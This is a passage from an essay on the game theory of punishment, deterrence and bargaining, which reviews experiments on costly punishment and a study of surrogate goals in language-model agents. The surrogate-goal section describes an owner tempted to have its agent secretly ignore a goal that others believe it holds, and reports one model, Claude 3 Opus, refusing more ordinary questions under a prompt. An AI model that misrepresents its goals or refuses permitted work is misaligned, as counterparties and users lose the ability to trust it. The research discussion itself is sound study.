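The rule works well in the prison, where nobody who followed it would choose 100 to punish the others. It is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's method for the ultimatum game, in which the responder has to calculate how much the proposer would lose from a refusal in order to decide how often to refuse. He could answer that a refused proposer only misses a gain, and that the responder is looking for the smallest sufficient loss instead of the largest possible one. That would reconcile the two, but it relies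 on a distinction between withholding and harming, which depends on what counts as the default outcome. For example, a parent who stops feeding a child is harming it, while somebody who stops feeding a stranger is withholding help.

In the cheating game, B does worse under the rule because, strictly applied, it forbids even planning to punish. Against an A that predicts B correctly 90% of the time, following the rule would lower B's average payoff from 1.7 to 0.2. B's best hope would be restitution, but A has little reason to make it if A knows that B won't punish a refusal.

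One commenter on the essay read the rule more loosely, as advice to look for ways to repair the harm and prevent it from happening again. The agent may accept one that hurts the offender if nothing else would work. An updateless B could follow this version by choosing the mildest penalty that deterred A and preferring that A never incur it. But the looser version no longer forbids harmful punishment, and prisoners who sincerely thought they were protecting a good norm could follow it while turning their dials to 100.

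Withholding also works less well in larger groups, because it harms members who have done nothing wrong. For example, suppose three members each have 20 tokens. A token is worth 1 to a member who keeps it, or 0.5 to each of the three if it goes into a common pool. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 30. If one member keeps his tokens, he gets 40 and the others get 20. They can retaliate by contributing less, but every token they hold back costs the other contributor as much as it costs the free-rider. If they can instead pay 1 to take 3 from a chosen member, four deductions take 12 from the free-rider, more than the 10 he gained, and the other contributor loses only what she chooses to spend.

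### Does punishing pay?

Two experiments from 2008 reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether costly punishment leaves people better off. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3. Defecting gained a player 1 and cost the partner 1. In some sessions, players could also pay 1 to take 4 from the partner.

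The economist Simon Gächter and two colleagues used the three-person game with 20 tokens. Yong (2008) reports in *Why punishment is worth it in the end* that they recruited 207 people and kept each group together for either 10 or 50 rounds. In some games, players could see what the others had contributed and then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

| Experiment | Effect of punishment on cooperation | Effect on earnings |
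|---|---|---|
| Pairs, cooperation gives the partner 2 | Rose from 21.2% to 52.4% of choices | No significant change |
| Pairs, cooperation gives the partner 3 | Rose from 43.0% to 59.7% of choices | No significant change |
| Groups of three, 10 rounds | 3.6 more tokens contributed | 4.7 fewer tokens per round |
| Groups of three, 50 rounds | 9.6 more tokens contributed | About 3 more tokens per round |

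In the pairs, people chose to punish only 6% to 8% of the time, but this was enough to cancel the gains from extra cooperation. Those who punished most tended to earn least, and in the version where cooperating gave the partner 2, the five highest earners never punished. Dreber and colleagues checked whether the high earners had simply met nicer partners by looking at how people responded to a defection. Successful players usually defected in return, while unsuccessful ones punished, and punishment often led to more defection or to punishment in return.

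*When Punishment Pays* replies that this result follows from the design. Players had to punish instead of cooperating or defecting, whereas most other experiments let them punish afterwards. The paper adds that pairs don't need punishment, because tit-for-tat can already sustain full cooperation. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) tested pairs in which one player was stronger than the other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well didn't help, and it sometimes made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

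Another reason not to apply the result to agents that predict each other is that Dreber's players were anonymous and met a new partner after each interaction. A new partner couldn't know who would punish, so punishers paid to punish without being protected by a reputation for it. B is in the same position when A can't see B's policy, and in that case B should forgive.

Gächter's longer games come closer to the case where others can foresee punishment. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a press release from the University of Nottingham, players who knew they would be together for a long time seldom had to punish, because the possibility of punishment was enough. Yong adds that even in their first ten rounds, these players contributed more and punished less than people whose game would end after ten. Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and final round, when some people still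 punished free-riders although it could no longer benefit them.

The long-run gain may depend on how punishment works. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* also found that groups that could punish earned less at first but more in later rounds. However, Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that Gächter's design restricted the punishment strategies players could use. People with more options might start feuds that use up the gains. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) suggest that losses may also carry over. If hunters weaken a lazy companion and themselves by punishing him today, they may all catch less tomorrow. Heavy early punishment could then wipe out its later benefits, although cooperation may also break down if nobody punishes.

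Outside the laboratory, people may learn about each other's past behaviour from third parties. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, a theoretical study, suggests that retaliation that lowers the punisher's own payoff could have evolved as a deterrent where others can give up some of their payoff to observe recent punishments. All of this fits the conclusion that punishment is worthwhile only when the people it is meant to deter can anticipate it.

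### Choosing among equilibria

The folk theorem allows many equilibria but gives players no way to choose one. A shared suggestion can sometimes help. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could produce high rates of cooperation over many rounds, even when nobody could punish. But in that kind of game, everyone prefers full cooperation to none. A message is less likely to work if the players prefer different equilibria, as in Chicken, where even programs that can read each other's code may make incompatible demands.

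The players can try to make the clash less destructive instead of trying to agree on who should win. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the players' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two countries that would go to war over some land could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the land as the war would have. Both would avoid the destruction. They would have to agree on the odds, but not on who deserves the land.

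Usually several such improvements are possible, and the players may disagree about which to use. The renegotiating programs described earlier guarantee each player only a minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that they can't guarantee more. When the players' interests partly conflict, their beliefs may keep them from improving on that minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

### Surrogate goals

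One kind of safe Pareto improvement changes what the threatener would destroy. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent an additional goal, called a *surrogate goal*, telling it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If it refuses and she burns the money, Bob suffers no harm.

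Unlike a policy of refusing every threat, a surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off. Bob also doesn't have to work out whether she is likely to threaten him or whether his agent should give in. But Alice must be able to trust that his agent really cares about the burnt money. And if the agent cares equally about both threats, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the real threat, though he would then bear the consequences if she overlooked the surrogate.

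The same idea could make punishment in the cheating game less wasteful. Suppose A acts for an owner, who tells it that if B destroys 1 unit of B's own wealth, A should treat that as a loss of 4 to itself. B can now punish A this way. B still ends up at −1, but A's owner keeps 3 instead of falling to −1, so punishment destroys 1 unit of value instead of 5. It still deters A, because A chooses as if cheating would leave it with −1.

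The surrogate punishment no longer deters A's *owner*, who would get 3 whenever A cheated. The owner would therefore like B to believe in the surrogate goal while A secretly ignores it. Bob has the same temptation, because he would be better off if his agent refused every threat to burn money. The improvement is safe only if the agent responds to the surrogate exactly as it would have responded to the real punishment or threat, and the other side can check this. Otherwise B has good reason to go back to the ordinary punishment.

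Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. For each scenario they sampled a model's decision 20 times, then compared how often it gave in to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the burning threat afterwards. They tried four methods:

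1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning trained the model on examples to answer burning threats as it answered ordinary ones.
3. A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a burning threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
4. The same three-step procedure used a model with extra training in the rewriting step.

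The three-step procedure runs each step in a separate conversation. The conversation in which the model decides whether to give in presents only an ordinary threat and doesn't mention that the original was harmless, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that nobody would get hurt.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The experimenters also used 1,216 scenarios without threats to test whether the models would start protecting money from fire even when nobody was threatening them. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the models could reason before answering, and by more than 10% when they couldn't. The simple prompt also sharply reduced one model's scores on tests of general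 ability, apparently because that model, Claude 3 Opus, refused more questions. The experimenters therefore favour the three-step procedure.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. The experimenters had to rewrite the instructions before the models' ordinary behaviour was sensible enough to use as the basis for the surrogate goal.

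The scenarios also offered only two responses, giving in or refusing. In practice, Bob might want to answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of his own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments didn't include a threatener who could choose between the real threat and the harmless one. They show that an agent can treat the two threats alike, but Alice would also have to notice this, believe it and choose to burn her money.
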